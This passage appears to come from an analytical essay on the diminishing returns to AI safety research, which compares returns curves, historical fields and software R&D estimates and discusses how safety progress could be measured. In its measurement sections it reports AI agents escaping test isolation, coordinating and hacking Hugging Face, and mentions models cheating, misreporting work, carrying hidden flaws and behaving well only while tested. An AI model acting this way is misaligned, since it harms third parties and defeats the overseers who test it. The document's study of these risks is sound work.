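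The full model allows for ideas getting harder to find, where an idea is whatever raises productivity by 1%. Using the economists' estimate for the whole US economy, Davidson assumes that the effort needed to find each new idea rises about fivefold every time productivity doubles. The extra research uses up some of the easier ideas that later researchers would have found, and its percentage effect on incomes shrinks over time. To a good approximation, the number of ideas found in the marginal researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total researcher-years so far, which again gives the logarithmic curve.

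This logarithm is better justified than the one for chips. Davidson assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a 10% raise does the same good at any income. Equal percentage gains in productivity are then equally valuable, so measuring progress in percentage gains, which makes the curve logarithmic, also measures benefit.

Much of the estimate's scale also comes from data, because both the spending and the growth that accompanied it are on record. The rest relies on judgement. He credits research with 40% of productivity growth, assumes that people worldwide get 70% of the benefit, and adds half again for the extra machinery that higher productivity pays for. Together, these assumptions multiply the result by 0.42. He also chose mostly by intuition how to divide diminishing returns between the difficulty of finding ideas and the losses when many people search at once, because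 the records can't separate the two. His estimate is 45 units of value per dollar, where 1 unit is the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Giving a dollar to someone who lives on $500 a year scores 100, and Open Philanthropy's bar for grants was 1,000.

An equivalent calculation for AI safety would need the amount by which last year's research reduced the risk. Hazem's default of a 5% reduction per doubling implies a value. If the stock grows 21% a year, it doubles 0.275 times a year, so safety research removes about 1.4% of the remaining risk annually. It is clearer to ask whether 1.4% a year is too high or too low than to ask the same about 5% per doubling, but nobody tracks AI risk in a way that would answer the question.

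### If safety research does harm

Davidson's estimate leaves out the damage that research can do. He cites experiments that make pathogens more transmissible, and warns that the harms of some kinds of research could reverse his conclusion. Two people responding to Hazem's calculator raised the same possibility about AI safety.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that the whole difficulty lies in making one's impact positive. In his view, even worthless safety research does harm because it takes up attention, and people who exaggerate their results encourage others to believe the problem is nearly solved. Michael Dickens thought the possibility of net harm was the biggest thing missing from the model. He believed much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. He was less sure that work on aligning current models crowds out the long-term work needed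 for much more capable ones.

Hazem hadn't considered this, but sketched a way to include it: a 90% chance that each doubling of staff reduces the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that each doubling increases it by 10%. The expected reduction from the first doubling is then 8% instead of 10%, which lowers a researcher's value by a fifth. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, the expected reduction is 2%, which lowers a researcher's value by four-fifths.

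Over several doublings, it matters whether the percentage applies to the original risk or to the remaining risk. If each doubling adds or subtracts a fixed 10 points, expected risk in the 60/40 case falls by 2 points per doubling. If the changes compound, each doubling adds more risk than the last in the harmful branch and removes less than the last in the helpful one. Expected risk then falls to about 97% of its starting level over the first two or three doublings before it begins to rise. A field that couldn't learn which branch it was on would do better to stop growing at that point, but a curve with a single positive percentage would show risk falling with every doubling.

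Another commenter pointed to a cost-effectiveness model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, that already allows for a project doing harm. By default, the model assumes that a small project on AI misalignment has a 96.4% chance of making no difference and that, if it does make one, there is a 70% chance the difference is good. With those odds, the project is worth doing only if the typical harm is less than 2.3 times the typical benefit.

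Neither Yudkowsky nor Dickens put a number on the harm, and they might not agree on which work causes it. Dickens favours theoretical work that companies can't use directly, which suggests that some safety work helps and some does harm. A single percentage per doubling would then average helpful and harmful projects, and the choice of project could matter more to a newcomer than the size of the field. Dickens advised people to stay out of AI safety until they can explain why past work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. He considered that more important than adjusting the model's inputs.

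Records from mature fields don't help with any of this. Transistor density, crop yields and drug approvals measure what research achieved but not the damage it did, so a curve fitted to them rises regardless of the damage.

### How much the shape is worth knowing

None of the AI safety calculations took its scale from a mature field. Data from mature fields could have informed at most the shape of the curve, and the shape makes surprisingly little difference for someone deciding whether to become a researcher now. The table shows what share of the risk one more researcher-year removes, in parts per million, when 3,000 researcher-years of work have already been done. Each column assumes a different reduction in risk from the next doubling of that work, and each row assumes a different pattern of diminishing returns over that doubling.

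| Shape of the curve | Next doubling removes 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 | 17 | 33 |
| Square root | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| Logarithmic | 5 | 24 | 48 |
| Fixed percentage of the remainder | 5 | 25 | 51 |

Changing the shape of the returns curve changes the estimated value of an extra researcher by a factor of 1.5 at most, while raising the 1% input to 10% changes it tenfold. Even with perfect evidence that AI safety has logarithmic returns, a prospective researcher couldn't choose between estimates of 5 and 48 parts per million.

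The shape of the returns curve matters more when a decision spans several doublings, as in the comparison of early and late AI. Evidence from mature fields would be most useful for such comparisons, if AI safety follows the same curve as those fields.

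## Whether a small, young field follows the same curve

Cotton-Barratt expected his law of logarithmic returns to break down at the very start of a field, where returns might be higher, and near the end, where they might be lower.

The 100-problem field from his spreadsheet doesn't follow the logarithmic pattern at first. If researchers start with the easiest problems, which take about 1 unit of effort each, doubling the effort nearly doubles the number solved early on. Going from 5 units to 10 solves about 4 more problems, going from 20 to 40 solves 8 more, and going from 160 to 320 solves 13 more. Each later doubling solves about 14 more, which is the logarithmic pattern, until the problems run out.

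Whether early returns count as "higher" therefore depends on the comparison. A forecast that assumes every later doubling will match the gain from 5 to 10 units will be too low. But assuming that early doublings gave as much as a doubling in the mature field would lead us to expect 14 problems where there were 4. This second mistake is easy to make with records from semiconductors and medicine, because they begin when the field is already large.

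### Mathematics and physics in the nineteenth century

Cotton-Barratt's only cited evidence on young fields is Wagner-Döbler's *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001), which uses publication records from 19th-century mathematics and physics to compare the number of people working in each field with the number of first-rate contributors. The physics data came from an index of journal articles, so they omit people who published only books, but Wagner-Döbler expected that group to be too small to matter. In both fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew roughly with the logarithm of the total, except in the early phases, when a square-root law seemed to fit better.

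If effort rises a hundredfold, a square-root curve multiplies output by ten, while a logarithmic curve adds a fixed amount for each of the about 6.6 doublings. The table scales both curves so that the first doubling of effort adds 10 units of output. The last two columns show the value of adding one more researcher as a percentage of what it was at the start.

| Effort, as a multiple of the start | Total gain, square root | Total gain, logarithm | One more researcher, square root | One more researcher, logarithm |
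|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 52 | 33 | 32% | 10% |
| 100 | 217 | 66 | 10% | 1% |

If the AI safety stock kept growing at 21% a year, it would be ten times larger in about 12 years and a hundred times larger in about 24. A funder would therefore get noticeably different answers from the two curves when planning for the next decade, and completely different answers when planning for a very large expansion.

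This study doesn't justify strong conclusions, though. It covers only two fields, both of which flourished, and it measures progress by counting first-rate contributors. Cotton-Barratt himself says it is unclear how good a proxy that is.

The result, like counts of first-rate discoveries, depends on how selective historians are. Rescher's principle rests partly on Lotka's law, which says that the number of scientists who publish n papers is proportional to 1/n². In a field of A authors, the number with at least n papers is therefore roughly proportional to A/n. Suppose historians treated everyone above some threshold of output as first-rate. If the threshold stayed at 20 papers, the first-rate group would grow in proportion to the field. If the threshold rose with the square root of the field's size, the group would also grow with the square root, and if it rose almost as fast as the field,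 the group would grow logarithmically. A shift from a square root to a logarithm could therefore mean that historians became more selective as the field grew, or it could mean that they remember founders generously.

Two of Wagner-Döbler's other findings cast doubt on the curve. The relation between the growth in manpower and the growth in first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly, which he took as a sign that science advances in cycles. Technical AI safety has been a field of any size only since about 2010, so its whole record could fall within one productive or unproductive period. He also found constant or increasing returns in mathematics when he measured output by new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of first-rate contributors, so the shape of the curve depends on the unit of output, as it did for chips and crops.

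### Which fields leave a record

Long data series exist only for fields that succeeded, and they usually begin after the founding breakthroughs. The semiconductor record starts in 1971, more than a decade after engineers built the first integrated circuits. The corn record starts in 1969, after American farmers had switched to hybrid seed. AI safety may be at a stage that neither record covers.

This selection affects the scale of returns more clearly than their shape. Suppose one in three young fields becomes productive and gains 10 units per doubling, while the others gain nothing. A forecaster who can't yet tell which kind a field is should expect about 3.3 units per doubling. The expected curve is still logarithmic, but a forecast based only on the successful fields would overestimate its slope by a factor of three.

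Selection can also distort the shape of the curve, in either direction. If fields survive because they were lucky early on, their records will show unusually fast initial progress and exaggerate how quickly returns diminish. If people start keeping records of a slow field only once it begins to do well, the unproductive years will be missing, and early work will look more valuable than it was.

Studies of new fields don't entirely escape the problem. In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008), Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues followed six emerging fields, but they started tracking each one after a discovery, a breakthrough or a surge of interest. One was the study of cosmic strings, hypothetical defects left over from the early universe. Until the late 1990s, cosmic strings competed with the theory of cosmic inflation to explain the structure of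 the universe. Astronomical measurements then favoured inflation, and fewer new authors took up cosmic strings, yet the field still gained hundreds of papers and authors every year. A publication count would make the field look healthy whether or not its central idea was right.

### Small numbers

The semiconductor industry was much larger in 1971 than AI safety is now. Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research that year. If it had employed only ten researchers, the industry would have had the equivalent of 2,500, about four times the 600 people in technical AI safety in 2025.

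A field's size matters because Cotton-Barratt derived the logarithm as a "large-scale average". If each doubling solved three important problems on average, and solutions arrived independently, about one doubling in five would solve at most one, and about one in twelve would solve six or more. With an average of thirty problems per doubling, the number solved would usually be within about 20% of that average.

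For the same reason, AI safety's own history can't show which curve the field follows. If one doubling of technical headcount solved three problems, the next would solve three more on a logarithmic curve and 4.2 on a square-root curve. Chance alone would hide a difference that small. Headcount has doubled only about four times since 2010, so there are few doublings to compare even if everyone agreed on what to count as solved.

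Some evidence suggests that small and large fields behave alike. Dong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, compared the number of authors in various fields with the numbers of publications, citations and references. They found power laws in every field they studied, including physics, mathematics and economics. This gives some support for applying one field's curve to another, but a regular relation between authors and papers doesn't establish one between researchers and solved problems.

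### Agreeing on the problems

Researchers can't pick the easy problems first if they don't know what the problems are. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a body of theory, methods and model solutions from which they learn which problems are worth working on and what would count as an answer. In a preparadigmatic field, researchers do not yet agree on the central problems, methods or standards of success, and each school starts from its own foundations. Kuhn's examples include electricity in the early 18th century, when there were almost as many theories as experimenters.

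*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanation by the AI safety research group Dovetail, applies the term to alignment in general and to the group's specialty, agent foundations, which looks for basic theories of agents and their goals. According to Dovetail, researchers agree on a cluster of problems that need a paradigm, but have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. For this reason, Dovetail describes many of its projects as attempts to find definitions.

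Recent papers disagree about basic questions, including what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, but finds that AI safety researchers and governance organisations often treat some of this work as marginal or as outside the field. The dispute affects the returns curve because the definition determines whose work counts towards the effort stock.

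*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) questions the goal itself, disputing both that researchers can solve alignment and that a solution would be enough. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a 99.9% success rate might be excellent in most of AI, but in alignment a 0.1% risk of failure could hide a catastrophe. It therefore calls for full transparency about methods, systematic adversarial testing and very conservative conclusions. Safety researchers probably don't share these standards of success yet, since the paper has to argue for them.

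There is a reasonable case on the other side. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects;
- stopping systems from exploiting flaws in the reward they are trained on;
- supervising systems when human oversight is expensive;
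- letting systems explore safely;
- keeping them reliable in conditions unlike their training.

That agenda led to work on alignment, on constraining harmful behaviour and on interpreting models' inner workings. With a ten-year-old list of problems, the field isn't in the position of the early electricians. But sharing a list of problems doesn't mean agreeing on what would solve them. Researchers can test whether a system exploits a particular reward, but they have no comparable test for whether a system much more capable than they are has the goals they intended. "Preparadigmatic" seems a fair description of work on the goals of such systems, but an exaggeration for much of the rest of the field.

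A lack of agreement would not by itself break the logarithmic law. Working on every problem in parallel gives roughly logarithmic returns even when nobody knows which ones are easy, but this requires a list of problems and equal effort on each.

AI safety researchers may not be spreading their effort evenly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in an online publication about AI, describes research gathering around a few small clusters, in a community where funders and researchers often know each other socially. It gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from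 some of its own work in the area. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also a large funder of AI safety.)

Without a list of the problems to be solved, we can't tell from the field's total researcher-years whether an extra researcher is worth more or less than a logarithmic model implies. Suppose that 2,000 of the field's first 3,000 researcher-years went into working out what the problems are, and that returns are logarithmic in the 1,000 spent on solving them. If that preliminary work is finished, another researcher-year is worth three times as much as a model based on all 3,000 would suggest, and another 3,000 would be worth two doublings instead of one. If the preliminary work needs 10,000 researcher-years, the next 3,000 will solve no problems directly, though they will bring forward the time when researchers can start solving them.

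### A disagreement about easy gains

This question came up in the comments on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022), a forum post that asked whether existential risks should come first even for someone who cares only about people alive today. A commenter who had written about the subject for 80,000 Hours' newsletter guessed that the first $1 billion spent on reducing these risks is very cost-effective, but that returns would probably be 10 to 100 times lower after tens or perhaps hundreds of billions.

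Lifland found the claim about the first billion plausible but not obvious. AI risk seemed preparadigmatic to him, so there might not be any easy gains, and he was unsure whether past work other than field-building had done more good than harm. The commenter mostly agreed, but still guessed at "diminishing log returns the whole way down", or perhaps slightly increasing returns within the first $100 million or 100 people. A third participant called logarithmic returns reasonable and said that a set of cost-effectiveness analyses had generally assumed them, but only for roughly the first $3 billion spent on AI safety.

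Nobody in the exchange cited data on how young fields develop, but the commenter's cost figures give a sense of scale. The commenter supposed that reducing existential risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, and the next point $100 billion or more. On a logarithmic curve, this is about 0.3 percentage points per doubling of spending. The commenter also cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 16% chance of existential catastrophe before 2100, so each doubling would remove about 2% of the risk. The figures were only illustrative and covered all existential risks, but 2% is well below the 5 to 10% per doubling that another commenter later suggested for AI safety.

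If Lifland is right that there are no easy gains, the first doublings achieve less than later ones, and a logarithmic curve fitted to a mature field overestimates what early researchers achieved. Today's researchers could be near the point where the early work starts to produce results or still far from it, so it doesn't follow that they are achieving little.

### When more people make each one more useful

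Returns increase when doubling a field's effort more than doubles its output. Shared tools are one possible cause. Suppose that building a good set of tests for dangerous behaviour takes 50 researcher-years and then saves every safety researcher 5% of their time. The tests would take 50 years to save as much time as they took to build in a field of 20 people, but only 20 months in a field of 600.

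Growth can also bring separate groups together. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur's *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* describes eight fields whose co-authorship networks began as small, disconnected groups and later merged into a connected whole. A result can spread much further after the groups merge, so a few extra researchers who link isolated groups might be unusually valuable. But AI safety has probably passed this stage. Transformer describes a community in which people can message each other directly, and criticizes the field as too tightly connected internally and too cut off from everyone else.

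Training could have the same effect, since newcomers learn faster when experienced people can teach them. Bettencourt and colleagues (2008) model a new field as an epidemic, in which researchers pick up an idea from those already publishing on it, spend time as apprentices and then pass it on. This explains how a field can grow exponentially at first, but it only describes how the effort stock grows. The benefit from each doubling of that stock could still be constant or falling.

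The same study also measured whether new fields become more productive as people join. In all six, the number of new papers each year followed

new papers = C · (new authors)^α

where C is a constant. With an α of 1.2, twice as many new authors would go with 2.3 times as many papers. With an α of 0.8, they would go with only 1.7 times as many. The researchers found new fields of both kinds, and some that moved from one to the other after a breakthrough or a major change in funding. Being young was therefore no guarantee of increasing returns, even when measured in papers.

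The evidence for increasing returns is somewhat better for single teams. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data on German research groups in three scientific fields and found increasing returns at some group sizes and at least constant returns at the others. It concluded that some of the groups would benefit from growing, and that more specialisation would raise total output. This might help someone decide whether to join an existing AI safety team or start a new one. It is weaker evidence about the whole field, because teams can become more productive as they grow even while the field runs out of easy problems.

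Any early period of increasing returns may also be over. The forum commenter guessed that it covered the first 100 people, and the fitted growth curve for technical AI safety passes that number around 2016. Spending has also passed the $100 million mark. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024.

Some bottlenecks now suggest diminishing returns. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. If the shortage is of mentors, another applicant adds little compared with what another good mentor could add. Transformer also reports complaints from language-technology researchers that newcomers to interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods. To the extent that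 they do, headcount is rising faster than useful effort.

### The case for keeping the logarithm

A defender of the logarithmic model can accept most of these doubts and still use the model, because the log-uniform belief was based on great uncertainty about how hard a field's problems are. That uncertainty is greatest when a field is young, so the argument from ignorance is strongest for young fields, even though they are least like mature ones.

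Another defence is that early work shapes what comes later. An attempt that solves nothing may still attract funding, train people or identify a better question. In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, one researcher-year added to a stock of 100 has grown to 100 researcher-years by the time the stock reaches 10,000. Early work could therefore have high expected value even if it had no direct results.

This influence can also be harmful. If the extra researcher-year draws later researchers into an unproductive approach, it multiplies wasted effort in the same way. Lifland excluded field-building from his doubts about past work, but the value of building a field depends on what its members later do.

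Cotton-Barratt defends the logarithmic assumption as practical. It is simple, makes calculations easy and doesn't require knowing how far along a field is, so he uses it when he wants a fast answer or can't settle the harder questions. He also wanted better models for the beginnings and ends of fields, and suggested simulating fields with different mechanisms to see how well the logarithm approximates each.

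A rough calculation gives some idea of the error from using the wrong curve for AI safety. The average value of a researcher-year is everything the field achieved while its stock grew from 30 researcher-years to 3,000, divided by the researcher-years added. The next researcher-year is worth 22% of that average if returns were logarithmic throughout, and 55% if they followed a square root. An analyst who used the logarithm when the square root was right would therefore undervalue a new researcher by a factor of about 2.6. Using the plain average would overvalue one by a factor of 1.8 under the square root and 4.7 under the logarithm, and would undervalue one only if returns were still increasing.

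## Evidence from fields closer to AI safety, and from AI safety itself

Software research resembles AI safety more than plant breeding or chipmaking does. It moves fast, much of it is young, and small teams can contribute. Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research in five areas of software:

- chess engines;
- computer vision;
- reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error;
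- linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints;
- SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

They measured output by efficiency, which rises when a program reaches the same performance with less computing or data. They then fitted the growth model from the discussion of mature fields, in which β sets how quickly progress gets harder and λ sets how much a field loses when many people work at once. The return to research is r = λ/β. If effort grows at a steady exponential rate, each doubling of effort goes with r doublings of efficiency. On the same scale, r is about 5 for chips and about 0.2 for corn.

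### Four ways to estimate a return

The simplest of the four methods they compared divides the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. Linear regression uses the whole series, but only works if the output never stalls or falls. Maximum likelihood finds the values of β and λ that make the observed series, including its random jumps, most probable. Regression and maximum likelihood both need at least four data points. With fewer, a Bayesian estimate is possible, using the available data to narrow a broad prior over the constants.

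Only chess had enough data for maximum likelihood estimation. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, record how much each version improves and how many tests they run on proposed changes, which gave 255 data points between 2013 and 2024. The other four areas each had only one average growth rate, so their estimates are Bayesian.

| Field | Return r | 90% range | Ratio of growth rates |
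|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

The chess range follows from a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary by the research organisation where the three authors worked, puts the most weight on chess because a single data point can't show whether the model fits.

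In chess, the simple ratio is almost three times too high. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year, which gives a ratio of 2.4. The ratio is reliable only when effort and output have both been growing steadily for a long time. If a field kept making progress without adding staff, the ratio would be infinite, and if it doubled its staff last year but had no new results yet, the ratio would be close to zero. AI safety has been hiring quickly, so a ratio calculated from a few recent years could be wrong in the same way.

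In the chess data, each test also contributed less when more were run per day. With an estimated λ of 0.39, running ten times as many tests a day made progress only about 2.5 times as fast. With a β of 0.48, doubling a large cumulative number of tests at a constant daily rate would give 2.1 doublings of efficiency, but doubling it while the daily rate grows exponentially would give only 0.8. If safety research is similar, two fields with the same total researcher-years could have made quite different amounts of progress, depending on how those years were spread over time.

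None of these estimates tests the logarithmic model, because the growth model already assumes that efficiency follows a power law and uses the data only to estimate the exponent. The same curve is logarithmic when measured in Elo points, the usual measure of chess strength. Stockfish's developers estimate that doubling computing time is worth about 99 points, so each doubling of tests was associated with a gain of about 82 points.

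### Machine learning and its computing power

Most later work on these returns is about whether AI systems that do AI research would make progress accelerate. In the simplest models, this depends on whether r is above 1. That threshold has no special significance for valuing an extra researcher, but the estimates of r are still useful because they cover the field that produces the systems AI safety researchers study.

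*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measured effort by the number of papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

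Counting papers leaves out the computers on which researchers run their experiments. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried a measure based on OpenAI, in which computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and staff for the rest. With continuous growth rates of 1.3 a year for computing, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for efficiency,

r = 1.1 / (0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is the return when computing and staff grow together. If only the number of researchers grows, every estimate in the paper's baseline model falls by a factor of about three, this one to 0.3 and those from paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.6.

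The penalty could be larger or smaller. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that researchers and computing power were good substitutes in one model. In another, which accounted for experiments getting more expensive as the largest systems grow, the two could hardly substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data were limited.

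Safety researchers also need computing power and access to recent models. If computing power makes up two-thirds of their effective effort too, doubling headcount without doubling computing power raises that effort by only 26%. Anyone who plots returns against researcher-years is assuming that everything else researchers need grows as fast as headcount.

The growth in efficiency is also uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take r to be about 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. But the efficiency estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to 10-fold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If effort still triples each year, r would be 0.4 with the lowest estimate and 2.1 with the highest.

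Part of the measured progress may not come from extra research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of it might come from better training data, or from a handful of innovations that help more as models get bigger. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves a lot of computing in large models and relatively little in small ones. Since computing power grew quickly throughout the period, they expect this dependence on size to have raised the estimates of r.

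Several of the published arguments also rely on the same few estimates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback from better AI could overcome diminishing returns. A companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, says that both papers draw heavily on Epoch's 2024 estimates. Their agreement with those estimates is therefore not independent support.

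### A score to improve

Machine learning is a young field that already shows diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that researchers have used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. This is mild evidence against assuming that AI safety, because it is young, must still have most of its easy gains ahead.

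The most important difference is that chess and machine learning have scores for measuring progress. Stockfish's developers can test a proposed change by playing the new version against the old one thousands of times and keeping whichever wins. The rules of chess stay the same, and everyone wants a stronger engine. Machine learning has also kept some of its measures. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026.

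A score makes research easier to measure. It also makes research more productive, because researchers find out quickly which ideas fail. Returns in software could therefore be higher than in the parts of AI safety that have no test of success, even if both follow the same kind of curve.

Applying the size of the returns in computer chess to AI safety would be a mistake. An r of 0.83 means that each doubling of effort cut the computing needed for a given standard of chess by 44%. The assumptions used to value safety careers are that each doubling removes 5 to 10% of the remaining risk. Nobody has shown that risk falls the way computing requirements do, so the chess figure is no reason to raise the safety estimate.

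### Measuring what safety research produces

Estimating returns in AI safety itself requires data on effort and output over time. The headcounts or a count of papers could measure effort, but the choice affects the estimate. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, a narrow measure of effort often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. For the same output, the narrow measure would make returns look lower.

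For output, the most natural candidates are:

- resistance to misuse, such as the share of attempts to get dangerous help from a model that fail;
- success in alignment audits, such as how often investigators find a hidden flaw that someone has deliberately trained into a model;
- rates of misbehaviour, such as how often successive models cheat on a task or misreport their work.

More capable models change all of these even if safety methods stay the same. A better model may recognise and refuse a disguised request for dangerous help, but it may also give more useful help when an attack succeeds. Investigators who use AI to search for hidden flaws will get better as their tools improve, but a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Chan and colleagues say that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee, so a fall in observed misbehaviour could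 partly mean that people are missing more of it.

Even if misbehaviour is observed perfectly, measured progress depends on the unit. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 4% of its tasks, which take ten minutes each, and a newer one in 1% of its tasks, which take five hours each. Misbehaviour has fallen 4-fold per task and 120-fold per hour of work. If people also give the newer model a hundred times as many tasks, the number of incidents has risen 25-fold. All three figures are correct, but a returns curve could slope gently up, steeply up or down depending on which one it uses.

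Another problem with incident counts is that they depend on what is counted as one incident. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from each other, coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This could be counted as one incident or, if each misbehaving agent is counted separately, as hundreds.

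Tests also change, because once developers have trained their models to pass a test, it stops being informative and someone writes a harder one. Researchers can join the two series of results by running both tests on the same model, but this assumes that the tests measure the same thing. If the model fails 2% of the old test and 20% of the new one, for example, this method treats a later fall from 20% to 10% on the new test as equivalent to a fall from 2% to 1% on the old one.

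The last confounder is what developers spend. A company can make its model harder to misuse by paying for more computing to screen conversations, or by hiring more people to attack the model before release. It can also make the model refuse more requests, including innocent ones. Each of these improves the score without any advance in research. If the spending grows along with the safety field, gains from spending will look like gains from research in a simple comparison.

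### What two doublings can show

Suppose someone solved all these problems and had a safety score that rises by 10 points with each doubling of the effort stock. They measure it without error at the start, after one doubling and after two. The table shows each curve's closest fit to those three measurements and what it would predict next.

| Effort stock, as a multiple of the start | Logarithm | Square root | Straight line |
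|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 20 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| 8 (predicted) | 30 | 37 | 46 |
| 16 (predicted) | 40 | 60 | 98 |

The wrong curves stay within about 2 points of every measurement, but two doublings later the straight line predicts more than twice the score the logarithm does.

With real measurements, an error of 2 points would be easy to overlook. The only evidence about the curve's shape is where the middle measurement falls between the outer two. If the total gain is 20 points, the middle measurement should show a gain of 10 under the logarithm, 8.3 under the square root and 6.7 under the straight line. If each measurement has a typical error of 3 points, the gap between the middle one and the halfway mark has a typical error of 3.7. To have an 80% chance of telling the logarithm from the alternative, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an analyst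 would need about eight independent measurements at each stage for the straight line and nearly thirty for the square root. Testing the same model thirty times wouldn't be enough, because any peculiarity of that model would affect all thirty results.

Sudden advances make a short series even less reliable. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced a neural network to judge positions. A jump like that between the second and third measurements would look like increasing returns, while the same jump between the first and second would make it look as if returns had almost run out.

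Four doublings would be considerably more informative. With the same typical error and a total gain of 40 points, the gain by the middle measurement should be 20 points under the logarithm, 13 under the square root and 8 under the straight line, so three measurements would usually be enough to rule out the straight line. Technical headcount has doubled four times, but an output series would have to go back to 2010 to cover all four doublings. A series that began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would cover only about one doubling if headcount has kept growing at 21% a year.

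More frequent measurements help less when effort and output rise together. Erdil and colleagues had 67 years of data on the US economy, but the correlation between effort and output was 0.974, so the data held only about as much information as 3 independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The effects of safety work and AI capabilities are similarly hard to separate, because the computing used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and safety headcount has grown fairly steadily too. Sixteen yearly observations with the same correlation would hold less information about their separate effects than one independent observation.

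### Data that would separate the curves

Developers could remove much of the effect of capabilities by testing old and new safety methods on the same models, as Stockfish's developers do when they play two versions against each other. The table uses invented figures to show the percentage of attacks that succeed.

| | Methods from 2023 | Methods from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model from 2023 | 20% | 10% |
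| Model from 2026 | 30% | 12% |

Comparing only the two models as released would show the share of attacks that succeed falling from 20% to 12%, a 40% reduction. On the newer model, the methods cut that share from 30% to 12%, a 60% reduction. Attackers would need the same time and tools in every cell, and defenders would need the same computing budget and the same rate of refusing innocent requests. Repeating this for several years of methods would give an output series with the models held fixed, though it would cover only threats that people know how to test.

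The effort series also needs more detail. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and running AI models. A similar breakdown for safety would separate spending on research into new methods from spending on applying existing ones.

As in the crop records, sudden changes in effort would be more informative than steady growth, but it matters why effort changed. If companies hire safety researchers when their systems start to look dangerous, effort and misbehaviour will rise together, and the research will look useless or harmful. The comparison would be cleaner if a funder closed unexpectedly for reasons unrelated to how the systems behave.

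An experiment can create such changes deliberately. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to measure the effect on what they invent. A safety funder could randomly assign teams of two or four people to a few dozen comparable problems or, more cheaply, vary the amount of automated research. If λ were 1, the larger teams would progress twice as fast as the smaller ones. With the λ from chess, they would be about 30% faster. This would show how much less each researcher contributes as teams grow, but not how much harder the problems become as the stock grows, which takes years to observe.

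The cheapest option on Cunningham and colleagues' list is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Managers of safety teams could answer the same questions now. Their answers would still be guesses, like the 5% per doubling used to value safety careers, but they would come from people who have watched teams grow and could later compare their predictions with what happened.

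## When machine learning changes and earlier safety work loses value

An effort stock normally gives a researcher-year from 2012 the same weight as a recent one. Safety researchers study systems that developers replace every few months, so some of their results may stop being useful before anyone needs them.

### A stock that shrinks as well as grows

The obsolescence rate, δ, is the share of the effort stock that stops being useful each year. With U for the part that is still useful and I for the research the field does each year,

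dU/dt = I − δ · U
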